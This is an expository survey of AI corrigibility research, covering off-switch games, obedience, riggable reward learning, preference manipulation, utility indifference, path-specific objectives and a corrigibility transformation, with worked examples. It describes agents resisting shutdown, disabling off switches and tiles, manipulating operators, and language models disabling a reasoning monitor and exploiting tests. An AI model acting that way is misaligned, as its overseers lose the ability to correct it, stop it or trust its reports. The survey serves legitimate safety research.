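In an *assistance game*, a human and a machine share one payoff, but only the human knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to study shutdown. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to the human. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

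Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8, and the human knows which. The robot's options are worth

- acting at once: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Waiting is worth 4 more than the next best option, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch or press it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either. Because the human's choice reveals whether the action is good, they compare this result to the theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off.

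Waiting benefits the robot only because the human's choice depends on the value of the action. If lightning hit the switch half the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the robot would do better to act at once.

The benefit of waiting also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth 10, acting at once is worth 9.82 and waiting is worth 9.9. A delay that reduced the value of waiting by just 0.1 would then make the robot bypass the human. Designers can't fix this just by making the robot less certain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value for the human. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

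### Humans who make mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the 50–50 example, waiting is worth 5 − 9e, which is better than acting at once as long as the human errs less than 44% of the time. A more confident robot tolerates much less error:

| Chance that the action is worth 10 | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Error rate above which the robot acts at once |
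|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

If the robot is certain, any chance of error is enough to make it bypass the human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same tradeoff in a model where the human mostly errs when little is at stake. They assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

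σ² × r − |μ| × c.

Here r is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from an informative choice, and the second is what it would lose if the human's choice were random. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch.

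*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates the human's preferences from what the human communicates. If the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

The same reasoning applies to orders in general. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers a human's preferences from a series of orders and may then disobey them. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human never errs. If the human does err, the robot can serve the human better than blind obedience would, but only by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best.

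If the assistant in the two-task example is 60% sure that a user who ordered B wants B, it expects to earn 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 from attempting B and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 from attempting A, so it attempts A. It will attempt B only if it is more than 64% sure that the user wants B. Under this design, the difference in difficulty gives the assistant a reason to ignore some orders rather than to change them, which makes manipulation less likely but disobedience more likely.

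### When the agent's model of the human is wrong

A robot that overrules people for their own good needs to be right about what is good for them. Milli and colleagues tested robots whose models left out some of the features the human cared about. These robots were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features to the model was much safer, because it made the robots more obedient and they still did better than one that simply followed orders.

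"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also proposes a check in which the robot obeys its first few orders and works out, for each one, which preferences would best explain that order alone. If the robot's model is right, those preferences should nearly always lead it to choose the action the human ordered. If they don't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. With ten orders used for this check, robots whose models were missing features did better than they had without it, and robots with complete models did just as well.

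Some errors leave the robot with no hypothesis under which the human's order makes sense. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a kind of assistance game). A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences, with both cases equally likely. One time in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. The faulty robot then believes the gamble is worth at least 2 whatever the human prefers, so it always gambles. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs everything the human can gain in the rest of the game.

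Letting the human order a shutdown partway through does not help. The robot can learn from the order which of the two sets of preferences the human has, but it believes that carrying on is better under both, so it can only conclude that the human made a mistake.

Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down whenever the human orders it to. This works if the robot can't avoid the stage where the human can give the order, and the human's expected payoff is then 0.9. But if the faulty robot can bypass that stage, it does, because it expects a small chance of being told to shut down by mistake. So forcing an agent to obey orders that it considers wrong gives it a reason to prevent those orders.

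This is a serious problem for assistance games as a safety measure, because people need a shutdown button most when something else has gone wrong. Carey argues that, to be safe in this way, a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. He prefers a shutdown mechanism that works as long as one small, verified module is correct, even if the robot's prior and reward function are wrong.

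### When the agent can learn without deferring

Even an agent with a good model may stop deferring once it can learn what humans want in some other way. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, sets out this objection. Suppose an AI system thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and that humans know which. It starts to act on the first, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that the first must be wrong. The other two now seem equally likely.

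Suppose a compromise between the two remaining functions would score 5 on whichever is correct, humans left to themselves would score 6, and the system would score 10 if it knew which function to pursue. The system could then score 10 by avoiding shutdown, studying humans until it knows which function is correct, and pursuing that one. Shutting down would score only 6, so the system has a good reason to defer only if the alternative is to compromise.

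The same option can change the result of the off-switch game. If the robot can disable its switch, observe the human until it learns whether the action is good, and then decide, it gets 5 minus the utility it loses by observing. Waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time gives it 4.1, so it disables its switch whenever observing loses it less than 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that, in their model, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information.

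According to Arbital, the system defers to humans only because it believes that their behaviour depends on which utility function is correct, which means it can learn which function is correct by observing them. If a designer made it believe that human behaviour was uninformative, it would have no reason to defer. It would average over the possible utility functions and behave as though it had one fixed utility function.

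Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. It gives the example of an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The system has a reason to ask humans about colours, but it can never learn from their answers that they don't want the paperclips.

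How much the objection matters depends on whether the system learns the humans' true preferences. If its prior includes those preferences and it learns them accurately, it will resist shutdown only when shutdown would be worse for the humans by their own standards, so its resistance does no harm. If it settles on the wrong preferences, it will resist just as firmly, and the humans will no longer be able to correct it. Designers therefore still need to get the prior right, although the system's uncertainty about preferences may give them more time to notice a mistake.

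### When the agent knows things the human does not

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), drop this assumption while keeping a rational human, a shared payoff and free human feedback. In their main example, an AI assistant writes code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

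| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. Her best plan is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. Suppose instead that the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and she still allows it only on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to 1.75, so the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

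If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had, always deferring would give an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant loses nothing by always deferring if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if the user already knows everything useful the assistant knows.

Giving the user more but still incomplete information can make the best assistant ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, it runs one type of code without asking. That type has utility 1, −2 and 3 on the three versions, respectively. When the user sees only the first digit, she allows code only on 2.0, so asking about this type gives an average utility of 1. When she sees the full number, she also allows code on 1.1, where this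 type does harm. Asking then gives an average of only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for running the code without asking.

Garber and colleagues found similar examples in which the assistant defers less because it has less information, or because it can send the user a longer but still limited message. These examples show only that such effects are possible, and how often they arise in practice is unknown.

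Garber and colleagues show that a user and an assistant can do better when the user knows less, if she decides from her own information and ignores what the assistant's request reveals. For example, she may refuse a request because she knows that most code would harm her version of the system, although the assistant asks only about code that would work there. An assistant that chose what she could see would therefore have a reason to hide information about her system from her, even though it wanted exactly what she wanted. Garber and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Emmons and colleagues, who found that assistants in such games can gain by tampering with what humans observe.

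### Learning rules that the agent can rig

An agent can't directly observe what people want, so its designers must give it a rule for working out a reward function from what it sees. If they choose the rule carelessly, the agent can influence what it "learns". The two-task assistant values the slanted message at 4.6 only if it accounts for the message's effect on what the user orders. If its rule is that users want whatever they order, it values the message at 8.2 and slants its messages as before.

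Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse this problem with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever answer it gets. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, and being a doctor gives a reward of 1 under the doctor's.

If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable*, because the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, not on what the agent does. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask. The process is then *riggable*, because the agent's behaviour changes the reward function it can expect to learn.

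A riggable learning process can make an agent accept a sure loss. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The banker's function then gives 9 for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father, and the doctor's function gives 0 and 1. Asking the father is better under both functions. But a child who asks the father becomes a doctor and gets 1, while a child who asks the mother becomes a banker and gets 9, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its possible reward functions would lead the best agent to accept such a sure loss.

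They also trained simple agents on a small grid, where money lay in one direction and a stethoscope in the other. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask either parent. Without an answer, it gave each career equal weight, so it could collect the money and count that as a reward of 4.9, although the correct reward function, the doctor's, gave it −0.1.

An agent may still be able to manipulate a process that is impossible to rig in this sense. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Rewards for a white win and for a black win each remain 50% likely, so the agent has not changed what it can expect to learn. It will still reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

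Armstrong and colleagues propose a general fix that uses counterfactuals. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write one itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function people would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because its note is not evidence of what they would have written. This fix requires designers to decide a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if humans can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Yet much of what people want from corrigibility is the freedom to step in and change what an agent is learning.

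### Preferences that the agent can change

All of this assumes that the human has fixed preferences for the instruction to reveal. If the agent's message can change those preferences, the diagram gains an arrow from the message to the preferences. This creates a path from the message through the preferences to the agent's utility that does not include the instruction.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both instructions are good evidence of what she wanted when she gave them, but they don't settle which of her preferences the assistant should serve.

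In another example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if he were already a believer, the same rule would lead the system to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts.

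Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with a system that does nothing. This is broader than a control incentive, because it includes side effects. They compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | Preferences that judge the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
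| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock people into their early preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on them |
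| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, with their natural development left unchanged | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those at the current moment, looking one step ahead | Still rewards influence that works at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set that is |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, all of which must favour the outcome over inaction | May allow only inaction |

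A system that serves a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet, which changes his preferences so that he no longer wants to be one.

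The two-task example shows why no simple choice of preferences works. Suppose messages now change what users want as well as what they order, and the honest warning about task B persuades enough of them to bring orders for A to 70%. The assistant attempts whatever they order. The designer can judge the result by what users wanted before they read the message or by what they want afterwards:

| Message | Judged by earlier wants | Judged by later wants |
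|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Honest warning | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| Slanted | 4.6 | 8.2 |

If the assistant is judged by what users wanted earlier, it does best to keep quiet about its poor record at B, because users who change their minds count as losses. If it is judged by what they want later, it does best to slant its messages. Neither rule leads it to give the honest warning, which most users would probably choose to receive. To favour the warning, the designer would have to say which ways of changing someone's mind are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that this may be impossible to determine from the formal model, since the same mathematics can describe harmful or welcome influence.

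## Can the objective be changed so that influencing the instruction gains nothing?

A designer can still reward the assistant for completing whatever the user orders, but change how its objective treats the order. The main proposals either give the assistant a bonus when it receives the order that yields less utility, or score its decisions as though they could not affect the order.

### Compensating the agent for the worse order

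In the two-task example, an order for A is worth 9 to the assistant and an order for B is worth 5. Suppose the designer adds 4 to the assistant's utility whenever the user orders B, whether or not the assistant then succeeds. Both orders are now worth 9, so the assistant gains nothing by sending the slanted message instead of the neutral one. This method is called *utility indifference*.

The assistant still tries to do B when the user orders it, because it keeps the extra 4 whatever it does next and success at B adds another 10. Raising the utility of success at B from 10 to 18 would also make both orders worth 9, but unlike the fixed 4, it would change how much effort the assistant is willing to put into B. If some extra effort could raise its chance of success by ten percentage points at either task, the assistant would give up as much as 1.8 in utility to make that effort for B, but only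 1 for A.

Any error in the amount still leaves an incentive: if the designer adds only 3.5, slanting gains 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Carey and Everitt trace the idea to a 2010 technical report by Stuart Armstrong. Soares and colleagues applied it to their shutdown button in 2015, and Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) and Holtman (2020) published later versions.

A flat payment goes wrong when the agent's prospects change, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. The algorithm that Carey and Everitt describe therefore recalculates the compensation for each way the agent might act before the instruction. For the two-task example, the compensation after message d is

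E[U | d, A ordered] − E[U | d, B ordered].

The assistant receives this amount whenever the user orders B, so on average it earns E[U | d, A ordered] after either order. It therefore chooses its message as though the user were certain to order A. In the shutdown version, the agent has one utility function for its normal task and another that rewards shutting down. Until someone asks it to shut down, it acts as though nobody will.

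Recalculating the compensation causes new problems, partly because the formula uses what the assistant earns *given* an order for A, and a message can change which users place that order. Suppose the assistant always succeeds at A for half the users, who have an easy version, and succeeds 80% of the time for the other half, who have a hard version. After a neutral message, 40% of each group order A, so an order for A is worth 9 on average. If a message instead put off everyone with the hard version, only the easy orders for A would remain, worth 10 each, and the compensation would raise the value of an order for B to 10 as well. The assistant would therefore gain 1 by steering users with hard jobs away from A, even though the compensation was meant to remove any gain from this kind of influence.

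The formula also depends on somebody's estimates. In the post *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Rubi Hudson objects that utility indifference gives an agent a strong incentive to manipulate its own beliefs. If the assistant could convince itself that it always succeeds at A, its compensation for B would rise from 4 to 5. Hudson also warns that predictions can be wildly inaccurate if they assume no shutdown even after someone has pressed a button that reliably causes one, because they depend on very strange and unlikely possibilities.

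### Scoring messages as though they had no effect on the order

Under *causal indifference*, which needs no compensation, the designer scores both messages with the chance of an order for A fixed at 0.4, so each gets 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6. The slanted message still brings in more orders for A, but they don't raise the assistant's score. Carey and Everitt attribute the method to a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor about maximising a quantity while ignoring any effect through a chosen channel.

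In the shutdown version, the agent maximises its expected normal utility under the intervention "no request arrives" plus its expected shutdown utility under the intervention "a request arrives". Because these are interventions, the agent cannot change how much each case counts. Using interventions also removes the problem with easy and hard jobs. If a third party ordered A for a random user, the order would be worth 9 whatever message the assistant had sent.

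Causal indifference requires less precise numbers than compensation does. If the chance of A were fixed at 0.7 instead of 0.4, both messages would get 7.8, so slanting would still gain nothing. The designer doesn't need to know how good the assistant is at either task, but does need to find every variable that carries the instruction. If users can also change their order by phone and the scoring fixes only the written order, the assistant can still gain by influencing the calls.

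The chosen probability does affect how the assistant prepares. In the earlier example, writing notes lowers its utility by 0.5 but raises its success at B to 80%. If the chance of B is fixed at 0.6, the notes are still worth writing before the order arrives. If the chance is fixed at 0.1, the assistant doesn't write them, because the expected benefit is only 0.3, less than the 0.5 it would lose.

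The table compares the methods when the assistant can write these notes or hand all its work to a helper before the order arrives. The helper succeeds at A 95% of the time and ignores orders for B.

| What the assistant does | Original utility | Flat 4 for B | Recalculated compensation | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral message | 6.6 | 9 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Slanted message | 8.2 | 9 | 9 | 6.6 |
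| Neutral message and notes | 7.9 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Slanted message and notes | 8.3 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Neutral message and helper | 3.8 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 3.8 |

With flat compensation, the assistant writes the notes, but they make an order for B worth 12. This gives the assistant a reason to avoid slanting, because it gains 1.2 from the extra orders for B. Recalculated compensation removes that reason, along with any reason to write the notes, because any improvement at B reduces the compensation by the same amount. It also makes the disobedient helper the best choice, because the helper is slightly better at A and the compensation makes up for its complete failure at B. Causal indifference is the only one of the three altered objectives under which the assistant writes the notes, rejects the helper and gains nothing by changing the order.

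### What the guarantees assume

Carey and Everitt ask when each method produces an agent that humans can safely shut down. Their standard, *shutdown instructability*, has three parts:

- The agent is *obedient*: it shuts down if the human requests it.
- The agent keeps the human *vigilant*: the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue would be worse for them than stopping it.
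- The agent is *cautious*: shutting it down would not leave the human with negative expected utility, where zero is a neutral level.

The standard includes caution because an agent could otherwise escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. A weaker version requires the agent to obey only the requests that actually occur under its policy, while the full version also covers requests that a third party might impose.

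For utility indifference, Carey and Everitt prove the weak version under four conditions. The first two apply whenever the agent's first decision is the best one for its normal task, assuming no shutdown request. In that case, the human must remain vigilant, and the agent must still be able to obey a request afterwards. Third, under every policy, it must be possible that the human requests shutdown and possible that they don't. Fourth, shutting down must be harmless whatever the agent has done. Under these conditions, a large enough penalty for failing to shut down produces the required behaviour.

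For causal indifference, the full version follows from two conditions. The first is that at least one obedient policy exists. The second is that, once the penalty is large enough, every policy optimal under the altered objective is cautious and keeps the human vigilant. The agent no longer has to be able to obey after every first decision it might favour, because the penalty leads it to choose one that leaves it able to obey. The assistant rejected the disobedient helper under causal indifference for the same reason.

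Both results are weakest on vigilance, the human's ability to tell when to request shutdown. Carey and Everitt use the term "bridging assumption" for the idea that an agent indifferent to shutdown requests will preserve this ability. An agent might preserve it, but neither method rewards the agent for doing so.

### Repairs and warnings

Suppose a fault in the order form turns every order for B into an order for A, and reporting the fault would lower the assistant's utility by 0.1. Under either kind of compensation, the assistant gets a utility of 9 whichever order arrives, so it doesn't report the fault. It doesn't report the fault under causal indifference either, because the scoring uses a fixed chance for each order, whether or not the form works.

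Now suppose the form works but the assistant's inbox is broken, so it can't read the order and always attempts A. Under causal indifference, this lowers its score from 6.6 to 3.6, so it will give up as much as 3.0 to repair the inbox. With recalculated compensation, it still scores 9 on average and has no reason to repair the inbox. Causal indifference therefore gives the assistant a reason to maintain whatever lies between the order and its actions, but not whatever lies between the user and the order.

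The honest warning about B has the same problem as the broken form. With the original utility, the warning raised the assistant's earnings from 6.6 to 7.8. Under compensation or causal indifference, the assistant gets no credit for the orders the warning changes, so it stays silent if writing the warning takes any effort. Carey and Everitt list the lack of incentive to inform the human properly as the remaining gap in causal indifference. A designer could reward warnings separately, but would then have to specify which messages count as honest warnings. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm instead constrains the agent's behaviour directly.

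### Path-specific objectives

A causally indifferent agent ignores how its decision affects the instruction. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this idea to anything an agent should not use as a means to an end. The paper calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are delicate because it may be unethical for a designer to rank them, and a system that set out to change them could do serious damage. A market price can be delicate because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

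To build a *path-specific objective*, the designer chooses a default action and works out what values the delicate variables would have taken under it. Every other action is then scored by the utility that would follow if those variables kept their default values while everything else responded normally. For the assistant, the delicate variable is the user's order and the default action is sending the neutral message. If slanting the message reduces the assistant's utility by 1, the slanted message scores 5.6, because the score uses the order the user would have given after the neutral message, and the 1 is still subtracted.

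The agent now maximises the same nested counterfactual that the definition of a control incentive uses to test whether an agent gains through its influence on a variable. The model used for scoring has no path from the action to the delicate variables, so by the path criterion the agent has no control incentive on them.

The designer also has to estimate what would have happened by default. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest simulating a policy that the designer trusts. Where that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate variables usually develop, or freeze them at their current values. The estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, because that would restore the path. When an agent acts over several steps, the designer cannot measure these effects by experiment without further assumptions, but can measure them in a simulator by rerunning the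 same random events with a different action.

Their first experiment is a small game in which an agent must fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long route takes so long that the agent earns only 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and earns 10. A penalty of 11 for pushing people would reduce that to −1, but the premise is that designers often can't specify such a penalty. When the score is calculated with the person's position held fixed, pushing them doesn't open the short route, so the agent takes the long route and earns 1.

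If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short route. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt made the agent choose a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the clear path. Likewise, an agent with this kind of objective doesn't try to change its instructions but still responds to whatever instructions it receives.

In their second experiment, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used the simulated recommender in which Krueger and colleagues had tested context swapping. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and population-based training copied the most successful recommenders every ten steps. Users' interests were treated as delicate, but their loyalty to the service was not, because winning loyalty with good recommendations is acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score that determined which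 recommenders were copied, calculating it as though the recommender had not changed users' interests.

Across 100 random seeds, all three ways of estimating the default reduced the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They added less than 15% to the training time and had no appreciable effect on how loyalty changed. Context swapping eventually made the recommenders more accurate and produced more drift, although it looked good early on because it slowed learning.

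People's interests still drifted under the path-specific objective, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. In this simulation, people always become more interested in whatever they see, so an accurate recommender changes their interests even if its objective doesn't reward it for doing so.

### Influence as a side effect

The recommender's behaviour illustrates the main objection to all these methods. In a version that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt credit to Armstrong and Gorman (2021), an agent may systematically influence a variable that carries information about its utility, even if it has no incentive to control that variable.

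Suppose the slanted message is slightly quicker to write, which adds 0.1 to the assistant's utility. With compensation, the assistant then scores 9.1 for slanting and 9 for the neutral message. Under causal indifference, it scores 6.7 and 6.6. Either way it slants its messages, as it did under the original objective, and 80% of users order A instead of the 40% who would after a neutral message.

Carey and Everitt give a similar example for shutdown, in which manipulating the human operator directly earns the agent a small bonus. Agents built with either method therefore manipulate the operator, who then sometimes fails to request a shutdown they would have wanted.

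Carey's *impact incentive* covers these cases, because it requires only that every optimal policy change the orders from what they would be under a baseline, here the neutral message. When slanting saves 0.1, it is the only optimal policy and changes the orders of 40% of users, so there is an impact incentive without a control incentive. If slanting saves nothing, the neutral message is also optimal, so there is no impact incentive. But the assistant may still slant, since both messages score equally on its objective.

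A designer has to use the diagram of the real world to check for an impact incentive. The scoring model in a path-specific objective has no arrow from the message to the order, but the message still affects orders in the real world.

Another problem arises when the agent learns from data what each message is worth. Suppose users who read the slanted message always order A and attach a detailed description of the job, while users who read the neutral message always order B and attach nothing. The assistant earns 9 on average with the slanted message and 5 with the neutral one. A may be the easier task, or the description may make any task easier, and the data fit both explanations equally well. To score the slanted message with the order held at B, the assistant needs to know what it would earn if a user ordered B and attached a description, which it has never seen. The first explanation predicts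 5 and the second predicts 9. If the assistant has learned the second, it will keep slanting its messages even though the designer changed its objective.

More varied data would help, but the estimate would then depend on the few users who attached a description and still ordered B. Those users may be unusual in other ways, so their results may not apply to anyone else.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept that an agent with a path-specific objective can still systematically affect the delicate variables, but they claim that it doesn't use those variables as a means to an end. That is enough only if the variables are *stable*, meaning that unintended effects on them are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but easily manipulated system to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They think political beliefs might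 be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences in many directions. But they know of no general way to prove that anything is stable, and their own simulated users were not stable.

This reply is more convincing for some kinds of influence than others. Influence that takes sustained effort becomes much less likely. Suppose the assistant could give up 1 unit of utility to run a campaign that raised the share of orders for A from 40% to 80% over a user's next five orders. With the original utility, the campaign would gain 5 × 1.6 − 1 = 7. An assistant that got no credit for the changed orders would lose 1, so it wouldn't run the campaign. It would also have no reason to search thousands of possible messages for the most persuasive one. The influence that remains is a side effect of something the agent wants for other reasons.

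Small penalties also become more effective. An expected penalty of 0.2 for slanting would stop either altered assistant, because slanting saves it only 0.1. With the original utility, the penalty would have to exceed 1.7. A designer who can detect slanted messages only occasionally would therefore benefit from removing the control incentive, even though this alone doesn't prevent slanting.

### Goals that accept updates

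The more recent *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes giving the agent a way to refuse instructions, then rewarding it for not refusing. It describes an agent on a grid that must cross a tile to reach its target. The tile may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. By default, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer bans refusals, the agent detours to press the button first. If the designer rewards it for shutting down, it keeps returning to the tile until a request arrives.

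Hudson's method changes the agent's goal in four steps.

1. Let the agent refuse, at no cost, any update that arrives through designated channels. An update can be a shutdown request or a change of goal.
2. For each action, estimate the total future reward that the original goal would give if the agent took the action and refused updates.
3. Pay the agent that estimate immediately, whether or not it refuses, and give it no reason to care about later rewards.
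4. Add a small bonus for choosing to accept updates.

Since the estimate assumes that the agent refuses updates, the agent gains nothing by preventing one it could have refused. The bonus makes accepting better than refusing. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept, even if no update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. It gets the bonus after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the action can't increase the bonus by altering the agent's goal or beliefs.

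Suppose the assistant's initial goal is to complete an order for A. After a neutral message, 60% of users ask it to switch to B, and after a slanted one, only 20% do. If it has to switch when asked, its original goal gives 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 for the neutral message and 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 for the slanted one. If it can refuse, the original goal gives 9 for either message. The transformed goal gives 9 plus the bonus for either message, and the assistant switches whenever a user asks. This only works because the assistant already has a goal, so the method suits instructions that replace an existing goal better than the first instruction an agent receives.

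Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that guaranteeing the agent would keep its goal through updates from the designated channels would never change which actions are best. Hudson also proves that, until someone requests an update, the agent serves the original goal as well as it would have without the transformation. This second result assumes that the original goal places no value on the agent keeping it, and that agents with different goals get the same results from the same action, apart from some chance that an update fails to take effect.

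The argument assumes that refusing a request loses nothing, which might not be true in practice. Suppose half of the users whose requests the assistant refused would cancel the whole job. Assuming refusal, the neutral message is then worth 9 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 6.3 and the slanted one 9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 8.1. The transformed assistant would slant its messages, even though it would have accepted every request. Unreliable refusal has a similar effect, since slanting would gain 0.036 if refusals failed 1% of the time. To deal with unreliable refusal, Hudson proposes basing the estimate only on cases where refusal succeeds, but this does not address what people do after a successful refusal.

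The method also leaves the assistant indifferent between messages that reduce its utility by the same amount, so Hudson recommends making any disruption of an update channel reduce the agent's utility at least slightly. If slanting a message saves 0.1 utility, the transformed assistant will slant it, as it would under compensation or causal indifference. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect.

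In experiments with the grid, Hudson trained each version of the agent 64 times. When the agent crossed an active tile, a request arrived 90% of the time. In the two settings where the designated tile was active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, while no other version did so in more than 10%. When the designer removed the option to refuse, the agent disabled the designated tile in 62.5% and 80% of runs. Forcing the agent to obey gave it a reason to stop the request from arriving, as in Carey's 2017 example of a robot with a programming error.

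In a second experiment, an agent earned a reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision could trigger an update that made it avoid unripe fruit from then on. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted an update in 98% of tests, compared with 5% for an agent with standard training. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid the supervised fruit while still picking unripe fruit elsewhere. Giving a large reward for updates worked nearly as well as the transformation in this experiment, but such a reward can lead an agent to seek updates.

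Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When their instructions described passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed version of that goal, the rate fell to 1%. The models still cheated about as often, in 92% of cases. Because the goal was given in the prompt, the result shows that the models can follow a description of a transformed goal, but not that training would instil one.

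To stop an agent from building disobedient helpers, Hudson lets it refuse updates to its helpers as well, and adds a penalty for creating any agent that is not corrigible. The proof assumes a known list of actions that create such agents. Hudson doubts that anyone can fully define "creating an agent", but is more hopeful that a system could learn the category from examples.

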